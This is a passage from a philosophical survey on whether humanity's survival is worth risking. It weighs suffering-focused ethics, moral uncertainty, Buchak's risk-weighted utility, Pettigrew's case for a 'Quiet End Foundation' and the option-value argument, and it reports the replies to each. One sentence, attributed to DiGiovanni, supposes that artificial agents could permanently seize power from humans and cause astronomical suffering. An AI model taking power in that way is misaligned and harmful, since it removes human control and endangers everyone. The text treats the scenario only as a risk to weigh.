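Reducing suffering can also achieve much more, by the values of the people considering it, than lowering the chance of survival. In the example with 0.12 units of happiness and 0.02 of suffering, suppose suffering has a weight of 10. With survival at 0.8, the future is worth −0.064. Lowering survival to 0.7 raises that to −0.056, a gain of only 0.008. Halving the expected suffering instead raises F from −0.08 to 0.02, which makes survival better than extinction. The future is then worth 0.016, a gain of 0.08,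 which is ten times as large.

Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would also welcome halving future suffering, because it would raise their F from 0.10 to 0.11. If survival fell to 0.7 instead, their F would drop by 0.01. So people on both sides can support safeguards against s-risks, while an attempt to raise extinction risk would divide them. Halving all future suffering would be extraordinarily hard, but cutting it by even a twentieth would benefit someone with a suffering-focused view as much as the fall in survival would, without endangering anyone.

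These reasons are mostly practical, and critics of suffering-focused ethics have long described cases where they don't apply. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. In this case the attempt can't fail, nobody would be left to retaliate, and the cause can't suffer from a bad reputation. Negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness, seems to imply that the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.

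Simon Knutsson replies in *The World Destruction Argument* that traditional utilitarianism has an equally disturbing implication. If the ruler could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be higher, traditional utilitarianism would require the killing. A traditional utilitarian therefore can't cite the weapon as a reason to prefer their own view. On the definition used here, the replacement wouldn't count as extinction, because a morally valuable successor would take humanity's place. Most people would still find the replacement horrifying, which suggests that they object to the killing as much as to the end of humanity.

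Knutsson's reply is less effective against someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed, since that person can condemn both rulers. But someone with a suffering-focused view about which futures are better can also accept that right. Smart's objection is aimed at people who think only outcomes matter and one must always bring about the best one. To condemn the ruler without relying on uncertainty or bad consequences, they would have to give up that principle, but they could still believe that an empty universe would be better than one full of misery.

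## Choosing under moral uncertainty and with an aversion to risk

Few people are certain how to value the long-run future. Someone might think that value probably has a ceiling, suspect that it might not, and also worry that suffering matters more than most people assume. These views differ on when to accept a higher risk of extinction, so that person needs a way to choose without first settling which is right. They also have to decide how cautious to be. The calculations so far have mostly ranked gambles by expected value, but many decision theorists think it can be reasonable to give the worst outcomes extra weight.

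### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two options that a civilisation might face.

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The upside-focused option makes a near-best future 14 times as likely. It also raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 20% and adds a 10% risk of dystopia.

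Suppose someone is equally confident in three versions of utilitarianism. On the no-limits view, a future can be good or bad without limit. On the ceiling-and-floor view, both goodness and badness have limits. On the ceiling-only view, only goodness has a limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill give these views the following illustrative values. The last column shows their average.

| | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
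|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

The scores below for the two options assume that dystopia is the worst feasible future and treat a near-best future as if it were a best feasible one. They are a reworking, not Moorhouse and MacAskill's own figures.

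| | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |
| Upside-focused option, with extinction in place of dystopia | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The safety-focused option wins easily, and the upside-focused option is far worse than certain extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same conclusion with this method. But if we replace dystopia with extinction, the upside-focused option scores 0.70 and wins, even though its risk of extinction rises from 20% to 30%. The risk of dystopia therefore decided the original comparison, and the risk of extinction had little effect.

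This result holds even if the risk of dystopia or the person's confidence in the ceiling-only view is very small. The safety-focused option would still win if the upside-focused option carried a risk of dystopia of just over one in 20,000, with extinction making up the rest of the 30%. It would also win with the original 10% risk of dystopia if the person placed only one part in 5,000 of their confidence in the ceiling-only view and split the rest evenly between the other two views.

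Averaging can also favour an option that ranks lower on views that together have most of a person's confidence. Without dystopia, the safer option scores higher on both views with a ceiling, by 0.77 to 0.70, and together those views have two-thirds of the person's confidence. The upside-focused option still has the higher average because it scores 0.65 higher on the no-limits view and only 0.07 lower on each of the others.

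### Putting rival views on one scale

An average like this makes sense only if a unit of value means the same on every view, and nothing in the views themselves guarantees that. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by 1,000 gives that view 1,000 times as much influence on the average, even though the same gambles are still better on that view. It is like measuring a room in millimetres instead of metres, which doesn't change the room's size. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view assumes that the difference in value between those outcomes is the same on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice arbitrary.

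They also think this method has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the no-limits view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better, so the value of a good of fixed size, such as one happy planet, shrank by the same factor as a share of that future's value. Someone using this method would have had to cut the no-limits view's influence over ordinary choices by that factor too, but learning that the universe is bigger seems a poor reason to ignore a view on which size matters.

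The same objection applies to methods that fix the values of the worst feasible future and extinction, or of the worst and best feasible futures. On the numbers above, both of these methods favour the upside-focused option, unlike the earlier method, so methods with the same flaw can lead to different choices.

A more plausible method gives every view the same variance. It takes a fixed list of possible futures, with a probability for each, and rescales the values each view assigns to them so that every view's values have the same spread. No view then has higher stakes than another across the whole list. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the two options come out almost equal, with safety slightly ahead.

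That result depends on the probabilities. If the four outcomes in the table of values are equally likely, the upside-focused option wins. If the best future has a 10% chance and the worst a one-in-10,000 chance, with the rest split evenly between common-sense utopia and extinction, safety clearly wins. When the worst future is rare, it adds less to the spread of values on the ceiling-only view, so the method scales down that view's values less and a 10% risk of dystopia counts for more.

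Pairwise comparison instead puts two views on the same scale by using a value they share. The no-limits and ceiling-only views both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad, so they plausibly assign the same value to the worst future. The two views with a ceiling plausibly assign the same value to reaching it. Together, these comparisons put all three views on one scale. With the numbers above, that means multiplying every value on the no-limits view by 10,000, so its worst future is worth −10,000 and its best is worth 10,000.

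The upside-focused option then scores about 1,667 on average, against 167 for the safety-focused option. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find the upside-focused option far ahead on this method. The multiplication makes common-sense utopia worth 1 on the no-limits view and 0.8 on the others. This is attractive because the views now give similar value to a small, happy society and differ on how much larger ones would add, which was their original disagreement.

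However, this method gives the most influence to whichever view has the largest numbers. Suppose the person also considers a version of the no-limits view that gives happiness the same weight but suffering 100 times as much. On that version, dystopia is worth −1,000,000, and 2% confidence in that version would be enough to make the safety-focused option better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid strong conclusions, but they note that the methods they find most plausible for comparing moral views, equal variance and pairwise comparison, both imply that more is at stake between extinction and the best future on the no-limits view than on the others. When every option is better than extinction, that view should therefore largely determine the choice, and this generally favours survival gambles. When dystopia is possible, people who agree on the facts and have the same confidence in each view can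 still disagree about what to do, because they compare the views differently.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Someone who is certain how to value futures might still refuse a gamble with a higher expected value than a safer option. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems perfectly rational to choose the first because she wants to be sure of a good day, even though each extra species would matter just as much to her.

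The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let p₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, p₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. The value of the gamble is

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The formula starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. The worse half of the possibilities then gets three times as much weight as the better half. According to *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024), Buchak suggests that five times as much is close to the limit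 of what is reasonable.

Someone who uses this rule breaks one of the conditions for measuring value through gambles, so the values in Buchak's formula have to come from something else, such as the total amount of happiness in each future. A future worth 0.5 now contains half as much good as the best one.

With r(p) = p², a 60% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, scores 0.6² × 1 = 0.36. A guaranteed future worth 0.5 ranks higher, although the lottery's expected value is 0.6. The break-even rule also becomes stricter. If every future without extinction had the average value, doubling that value could justify lowering the chance of survival from 0.8 to about 0.57, compared with 0.4 under expected value.

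With this much caution, one should give up a safe future worth 0.2 for a lottery between the best future and extinction only if the chance of success is above 45%, instead of the 20% required without that caution. For a safe future worth 0.0001, a chance above 1% is enough, instead of 0.01%. So anyone who values common-sense utopia that little should still prefer a very risky lottery.

The same caution can also count against survival itself. Suppose humanity, if it survives, has a 60% chance of a future worth 1 and a 40% chance of a future worth −1. The expected value is 0.2, but the risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, which is worse than extinction, valued at 0. Survival would be better only if the chance of the good future were above about 71%. Caution favors extinction here because survival could lead to something worse, whereas extinction was the worst outcome in the earlier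 lottery.

### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses this theory to challenge people who think protecting the long-run future should be a top priority. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and suffering has negative value. The model has four possible futures.

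| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all living wonderful lives | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happier but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: as long and populous as the happy future, with nearly everyone in constant suffering | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

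A donation to either charity changes the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund has an expected gain of about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life. It makes the long miserable future more likely, but it adds 100 times as much probability to the long happy one. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation has an expected loss of about a billion years of such life.

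Pettigrew then uses r(p) = p¹·⁵, which makes a 50% chance of seeing 100 birds about as good as seeing 35 for certain. This reverses the order of the options, making the Quiet End Foundation the best and the Happy Future Fund the worst.

Under this function, the long happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the long miserable future's weight rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has almost five times as much weight as the happy one, and it is as bad as the happy one is good. Making survival more likely therefore does more harm than good by this measure.

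Pettigrew checks whether other assumptions would make the Happy Future Fund the better choice. The result holds whatever the initial risk of extinction, including Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. Counting other sentient beings doesn't change it, because they could suffer too. Art and knowledge might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.5, they would reverse the result only if they multiplied the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, and with an exponent of 1.6 even a factor of eight wouldn't be enough.

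The result can reverse if both charities also improve the futures in which humanity survives. A modest improvement puts the Happy Future Fund ahead with an exponent of 1.5, but with an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead even if the long happy future becomes 18 times as likely relative to the long miserable one.

The assumption that the long happy future is so unlikely matters even more, because risk-averse functions like these shrink small chances of a good outcome proportionally more than large ones. Suppose the long happy future had a 10% chance and the long miserable one a 0.1% chance, keeping the ratio at 100 to 1. With an exponent of 1.5, their weights would be about 3.2% and 0.15%, and the donor should help to prevent extinction. At this ratio, the result reverses once the long happy future's chance exceeds about one in 10,000 with an exponent of 1.5, or about 1% with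 an exponent of 2.

If the long happy future counts as the best feasible one, Pettigrew's numbers imply a quality, F, of only about 0.00001 on the scale used earlier, compared with MacAskill's illustrative figure of 0.1. Someone who accepts MacAskill's figure because they think excellent futures are fairly likely, and who also thinks terrible futures are rare, can be moderately risk-averse without wanting to hasten extinction.

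### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew argues that it may apply to everyone, because we should consider other people's attitudes to risk when our choices could harm them. He imagines a mountaineer leading a group of eight, all roped together, towards a dangerous stretch. If she falls, all of them will be badly hurt. They agree about the odds, the value of reaching the summit and how bad an injury would be, but three would rather go down and five would rather go on. She can't consult them in time. Pettigrew thinks she should take them down, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight.

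Buchak's own, stricter principle is that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should use the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a one-in-a-million chance that someone is so cautious shouldn't decide the matter. He also thinks governments are allowed to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people find the risk unacceptable. He suggests averaging everyone's attitudes, giving more weight to cautious ones. Since most people are fairly cautious and future people probably will be too, the average might favour the Quiet End Foundation.

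In reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the mountain case. The leader may have a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon who doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk may still perform a risky but beneficial operation if the patient has agreed to it. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might be cautious.

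They also question why other people's attitudes to risk should guide us at all. If such an attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, other people have little reason to follow it, except perhaps when acting as that person's legal or elected representative. If it reflects what is good for the person, following it can conflict with impartiality. In the following case, each number is a benefit to Ann or Bob.

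| Chance | Policy A: Ann | Policy A: Bob | Policy B: Ann | Policy B: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 98% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Ann and Bob both use r(p) = p², Ann's prospects score 1 under policy A and about 0.98 under policy B, while Bob's prospects score 0.0005 under A and 0.0004 under B. Both therefore prefer A. But in every row the two policies produce the same pair of benefits and differ at most in who gets which, so an impartial person would seem to have no reason to prefer A. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising response is to deny that people's attitudes to risk reflect what is good for them. Denying this would remove one reason for deferring to those attitudes.

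Mogensen draws a different lesson from a similar case. If we owe people respect for their attitudes to risk, we should surely choose policy A, which both people prefer. Pettigrew's method doesn't require this, because it applies one combined attitude to risk to everyone's total welfare, and the two policies always produce the same total. Respect that required policy A also wouldn't fit the morality Pettigrew starts from, which is concerned only with good outcomes.

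Pettigrew responds that only the choice of attitude to risk needs to be justifiable to other people, because a theory of the good already settles how to value outcomes. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. Suppose you chose policy B knowing that Ann and Bob both wanted A. You could hardly defend yourself by saying that you had used their attitude to risk, since every attitude to risk would have allowed you to choose B.

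Future people create a further problem, because what we do now affects which of them will exist. To work out someone's risk-weighted welfare, we need to know how well off they would be in every possible outcome, but Mogensen thinks a person has no level of welfare, not even zero, in a future where they never exist. Considering only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem but leave out almost everyone in the distant future. He also considers a rule that first assesses each possible population and then weighs the populations by risk. In one case, adding a person with a life worth living to an otherwise identical gamble lowers its score under this rule from 6.67 to 4.56.

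Our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The earlier child would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. If the parent has the earlier child, that child's caution implies that the parent should have waited. If the parent waits, the later child's love of risk implies that the parent should have had the earlier child. So whichever choice the parent makes, the principle implies that it was wrong.

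These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone should be very cautious about the long-run future, but they don't apply to donors who are simply relying on their own cautious attitude.

### Other ways to avoid a miserable future

For those donors, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that extinction isn't the only way to avoid a miserable future. Guarding against permanent totalitarianism, for example, could shift some probability from miserable futures to middling or happy ones. However cautious a donor is, that is better than shifting the same amount from miserable futures to extinction.

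In Pettigrew's model, raising the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 lowers the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion, and it also makes the good futures less likely. With an exponent of 1.5, shifting that one-in-a-trillion chance from the miserable future to a middling one would do about 1.7 times as much good, without endangering anyone.

Trying to hasten extinction could also increase the risk of misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that humanity would die out voluntarily, since most people want children. Realistic attempts would probably involve violence, and the survivors of a failed attempt might be less able to cooperate. Critics of such attempts have also argued this on behalf of suffering-focused views. In Pettigrew's model, an attempt that added even a one-in-a-trillion chance of long-lasting misery would do more harm than good. Pettigrew doesn't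 recommend hastening extinction. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and hopes that people will think more carefully about the place of risk in moral decisions.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that a risk-averse person might still prefer early extinction if it could come without these dangers. But they describe a case where Buchak's theory gives strange advice. Our planet and another have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias; otherwise, both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100, and extinction 0. With r(p) = p², one such planet scores −2, so its extinction would be better. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and end civilisation there too, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Our planet ends up extinct either way.

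The theory scores dying out now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, although waiting seems better because it might prevent a second gamble that the theory considers too risky to allow. Waiting halves both the chance that the other planet becomes a utopia and the chance that it becomes a dystopia. But the weight on utopia falls by three-quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight on dystopia falls by less than half, from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good reason to reject the theory, but it is at least a reason to be wary of using the theory to decide whether humanity should survive.

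### What caution means for a survival gamble

Caution of this kind counts most strongly against a survival gamble when the safe future is already valuable. Suppose the values in the earlier table measure amounts of good. On the ceiling-and-floor view, using r(p) = p² lowers the score of the safety-focused option from 0.77 to 0.72 but halves the score of the upside-focused option from 0.60 to 0.30. On the no-limits view, the upside-focused option again scores 0.30 with this r, while the safety-focused option falls from 0.05 to below 0.003, because almost all of its value came from a 5% chance of a near-best future.

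If the upside-focused option had a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 30% chance of dystopia and no chance of extinction, its expected value on either of these views would be 0.4, but its risk-weighted value would be −0.02. A person this cautious who valued common-sense utopia at 0.8 should refuse to trade it for this gamble, and should prefer extinction if the gamble were humanity's only way to survive.

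## Whether survival keeps the choice open

Someone who expects more harm than good from the future may still have a reason to want humanity to survive for now. People who survive can learn more about what is valuable and what their future is likely to contain, and they can end their civilisation or keep it small if they find that the future will be bad. Extinction can't be undone, however good humanity's future would have been. On this argument, survival has a great deal of option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

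If the argument works, it counts against most survival gambles, and it matters most to people who think F may be negative. They would not have to decide now whether survival is worthwhile, because their descendants could decide later with better information.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom gave a version of the argument in 2013. He wrote that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future. He thought this required preventing any existential catastrophe, which includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

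MacAskill wrote in 2014 that as long as humanity survives, it can always choose to let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, to greatly reduce its numbers.

A master's thesis by Rozendal (2019), *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, quotes both passages and examines the assumptions the argument depends on. Keeping an asset usually has high option value when people don't know whether they will want it later and can't get it back once it is gone. Human civilisation roughly meets both conditions. Another intelligent species might evolve after us, but nobody could choose to bring humanity back after learning that its extinction was a mistake. Option value also depends on whether the people who learn more will be able to act on what they learn, which Rozendal thinks is the weakest point of the argument.

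Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether to settle space, a more modest choice than whether to end civilisation. They think leaving this choice to our descendants is valuable only if those descendants would choose better than we could. Our descendants would need better values than ours, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. To hold back from settling space, they would also have to reach a fairly high standard in all of these areas. Even if everyone agreed that settlement was wrong, they might have to resist strong economic incentives and ensure that no group broke the agreement.

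Holding back could also be harder than making one decision. In his essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021), Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, doubts that a small paradise confined to Earth would be stable. He suggests that keeping competition and changing values under control for millions of years might take technology so advanced that its owners could just as well build an enormous paradise.

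Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think the option of holding back has some value on nearly every moral view. It would do harm only if altruistic descendants held back in cases where we would have wanted them to go ahead, which seems unlikely. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option is worth 0.07. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 0, descendants who always stopped bad futures and never stopped good ones would add about 0.22, roughly three times as much. An option worth 0.07 could change the verdict for someone who thought survival was slightly bad, but not for someone who thought it was much worse than extinction.

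### A choice in two stages

A simple decision tree shows how much control survivors would need. Suppose humanity can either go extinct now, which is worth 0, or survive. If it survives, there is a 40% chance that its future is worth +1 and a 60% chance that it is worth −1. Without any later choice, survival is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

Extinction is better than survival in this example if the survivors have no later choice. But suppose there is a second stage, in which they discover which future they face before it has done any harm. If they always end the bad future and keep the good one, survival is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, although the chances of the two futures haven't changed.

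Let c be the probability that survivors stop a bad future. The expected value of survival is then

0.4 − 0.6 × (1 − c) = −0.2 + 0.6c.

| Chance that a bad future is stopped (c) | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1/6 | −0.1 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 |

Survival is better than extinction when c is greater than one third. This helps explain the argument's appeal, because even someone who thinks the future is more likely to be bad than good doesn't need much faith in their descendants to want humanity to continue.

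The threshold rises quickly if the bad future is worse than the good one is good. c has to exceed two thirds if the bad future is worth −2, and about 93% if it is worth −10. Survivors may also make the opposite mistake. Rozendal points out that a small group could make humanity go extinct when its future looked overwhelmingly positive. If the chance of that in the good future were one in four, c would have to exceed one half.

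Learning the truth is also useless without the power to act on it. Rozendal imagines a button that would permanently end all sentient life in the universe, but that disappears after an hour. You don't press it because you believe, on thin evidence, that the future will be good on balance. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes far less energy to create than happiness, and it becomes clear that you made a terrible mistake. The survivors can't act on this discovery because the button is gone, so c is still 0.

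We also can't count on learning enough to judge the future. Rozendal notes that specialists in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, have shown that every known theory has implications many of them find unacceptable. The thesis concludes that we shouldn't expect agreement soon. New evidence could also reverse our judgment more than once, so survivors might act on one discovery just before making another that supported the opposite choice.

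Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that a perfect calculation of the future's expected value would already include anything our descendants might do to limit the harm. In the tree, F is −0.2 if nobody can stop bad futures and 0 if survivors stop a third of them. Anyone who has allowed for this when estimating F can't count option value as a further reason to avoid extinction.

### The futures that most need stopping

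The tree uses the same value of c for every bad future, which assumes that a civilisation's ability to stop is unrelated to why its future is bad. Gloor thinks this is the main mistake in what he calls the naive version of the argument. If careful, altruistic people who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. He expects most of the suffering to come from futures where things unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

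*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum essay, collects several statements of this objection. People in a dystopia are very unlikely to be both able and motivated to reflect carefully and then agree to stop existing. If they were, it would be hard to explain how their world had become so dystopian.

Rozendal makes the same argument by sorting future civilisations by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if their prospects looked bad. Survival has option value only if a civilisation has both the ability and the motivation. But such a civilisation would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so its future would probably be good anyway. The futures people fear mostly come from civilisations that are powerful but unwise or badly coordinated.

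The effect on c can be large. Suppose half of all surviving civilisations are wise and able to stop, and four-fifths of these have good futures. This half accounts for the whole 40% chance of a good future and for 10 percentage points of the 60% chance of a bad one. The other half have bad futures and can't or won't stop them. So half of all surviving civilisations could stop, but they account for only a sixth of the bad futures. With c at one sixth, survival is worth −0.1, which is still worse than extinction.

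Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers for someone who is morally uncertain. This person thinks that, after ideal reflection, they are equally likely to hold a view focused on preventing bad things or a balanced view that also values creating good ones. They also think indifferent actors and good actors are equally likely to control the future. Before allowing for any later choice, they value space settlement as follows.

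| View after reflection | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. Good actors would share the person's considered view, so they would stop settlement if it were worth −10, raising that value to 0. Indifferent actors would continue, so the −100 would remain. The average would rise only to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If indifferent actors also stopped whenever settlement was bad, the average would rise to 25, a gain of 28.75. The good actors' restraint therefore provides less than a tenth of the benefit of full control.

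The value of survival also depends on which bad futures survivors would stop. The threshold of one third applies to the share of expected harm they prevent, which may be much smaller than the share of bad futures they stop. Suppose the 60% chance of a bad future divides evenly between mild ones worth −0.2 and terrible ones worth −1.8, so that the average is still −1. If survivors stop 80% of the mild ones but only 5% of the terrible ones, they stop 42.5% of bad futures, which is more than one third, but prevent only 12.5% of the expected harm. Survival is then worth −0.125.

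Even a civilisation that wants to stop may become unable to. DiGiovanni argues that if people begin to settle space before they have reflected together for long enough, the distances between settlements could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. They may therefore lose the choice long before they know which way to choose. He adds that artificial agents might permanently take power from humans and then cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Humans would then have lost the choice without going extinct.

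*The expected value of the long term future* points out that the people who suffer are relatively unlikely to be the ones who can choose to end civilisation. If our descendants are selfish and benefit from the suffering of powerless beings, we may not want to leave the choice to them. If they are altruistic, we do want civilisation to continue, but mainly because they would do good in many ways, and only partly because they could decide to end it.

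A commenter on the forum essay doubts that thoughtful human control would be enough. Many people value retribution, punish outsiders, or think free will matters more than preventing harm, and they might accept an enormous risk of suffering for enormous benefits. They could reflect for centuries without reaching the conclusions the commenter hopes for. Keeping a choice open is most valuable to the person who will later make it, and in this case someone else would make it.

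### What the replies save

The objection doesn't show that c is 0. Survivors might act before a future becomes terrible, and c needn't stand for complete success. If they removed a third of the harm from every bad future, survival would be worth as much as if they completely prevented a third of them. Gloor agrees that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long, careful reflection, and wiser descendants could reduce it. They might also make discoveries that change how we think about suffering, for instance about ethics in an infinite universe. They might learn that the greatest harm would come from failing to help beings elsewhere.

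The argument is also stronger for people whose main doubts are moral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish two reasons for being unsure whether the future will be good. Someone who trusts future people to be thoughtful and altruistic, but doesn't know whether to accept a suffering-focused view, has a good reason to let them decide, because they will know more about which view is right. Someone else might doubt that future people will be altruistic, and leaving the choice to them would not ease that doubt.

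Future people could make better choices than we would without sharing exactly our values. Someone who cares about only one goal might do well to leave the decision to descendants who give equal weight to that goal and two others, because the descendants could know so much more that they would still achieve more of it. This is plausible if the three goals are compatible, but less convincing if the person cares only about preventing suffering and the descendants would accept suffering to achieve their other goals.

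Some people have argued that even a credence of 1–20% in an optimistic view is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, because survivors could find out whether that view is right. Gloor thinks this gives option value far too much weight, and the tree supports his position. Suppose survival is worth +1 on an optimistic view and −1 on a pessimistic one. The table shows how much control survivors need at different credences in the optimistic view.

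| Credence in the optimistic view | Minimum c for survival to be as good as extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% |

A small credence in optimism could make survival worthwhile, but only if survivors are very good at stopping bad futures or the optimistic view has much higher stakes. If that view valued the future at +9 instead of +1, a credence of 10% would be enough for survival to break even without any later choice. Survival would then be justified by the size of the possible good rather than by option value. This also assumes that the two views' values can be put on a common scale.

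Gloor mentions another reason for optimism. If many people come to accept an optimistic view after long reflection, they may also build the kind of future that is good by that view's standards. By those standards, such futures would be better than someone still uncertain would expect. In the tree, the good branch would then be worth more than +1, and survivors would need less control over the bad one.

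*Existential risk as common cause* argues that people who value very different things share an interest in preventing extinction, even if they don't agree on an optimistic view, because art, friendship, knowledge and justice all require someone to exist. A commenter replied that the same reasoning could equally unite people in favour of extinction, which would prevent all future suffering, cruelty and injustice. Survival keeps nearly every human aim and nearly every human evil possible, so anyone asking whether it is worthwhile still has to compare the two.

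The most promising reply seems to be that people can often stop a bad practice without ending civilisation. A society that mistreats sentient machines could free them or stop making them, and its citizens would give up some cheap labour but not their lives or their children's. Many people who would never agree to extinction might agree to this. Successful reform would also lead to a future worth more than 0, the value of extinction. If survivors can turn a future worth −1 into one worth +0.5, the value of c above which survival is better than extinction falls from one third to about 22%.

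This reply answers the part of the objection that depends on how hard it is to persuade a whole civilisation to die out. But someone still has to notice that the practice is wrong and have the power to stop it. The machines may have no vote, and their owners may be powerful. The harm can continue as long as its defenders are in charge, so the reply works best for abuses that persist through ignorance or habit and worst for those that keep a ruling group in power.

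### Mediocre futures and terrible ones

The option of ending civilisation is worth nothing to someone who fears only that the future will be mediocre. Suppose every future in which civilisation survives is worth either 0.1 or 1, and extinction is worth 0. Both futures are better than extinction, so this person already has a reason to prefer survival, and survivors who learned which future they had would never choose extinction. Whether this person should accept a higher risk of extinction depends on how much doing so would raise F and on whether people could later improve a mediocre future.

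The ability to wait can still matter to this person, because a safe society might be able to take the gamble later. Suppose they are unsure whether common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 or 0.2, and think both equally likely. On average it is worth 0.5, so the 60–40 lottery looks better, at 0.6. If they could first find out which value was right, they would keep the utopia when it was worth 0.8 and take the lottery when it was worth 0.2. That plan is worth

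0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

Taking the lottery at once gives up the chance to learn that the safe future was better. Waiting is worthwhile here if the utopia's citizens have more than a 50% chance of settling the question and acting on the answer, provided that waiting doesn't make the lottery worse. As before, waiting could fail because contented people may never investigate whether they are missing something, and may refuse to gamble if they find out that they are. But much less would be lost here, since the worst result of waiting is a pleasant society worth 0.2.

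The argument is much less reassuring to someone who fears terrible futures. The most harmful futures are likely to be the hardest to stop, and they also raise the share of harm that survivors must prevent. Gloor shows how much more these futures can matter to people who care mainly about preventing bad things. He supposes a 10% chance that life on Earth carries on as it is now and a 10% chance that space settlement creates astronomical suffering. On these people's views, reducing the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would do vastly more good than abolishing all suffering in the futures where life carries on as now. An option that thoughtful people would use only in fairly decent worlds would hardly change the total amount of suffering.

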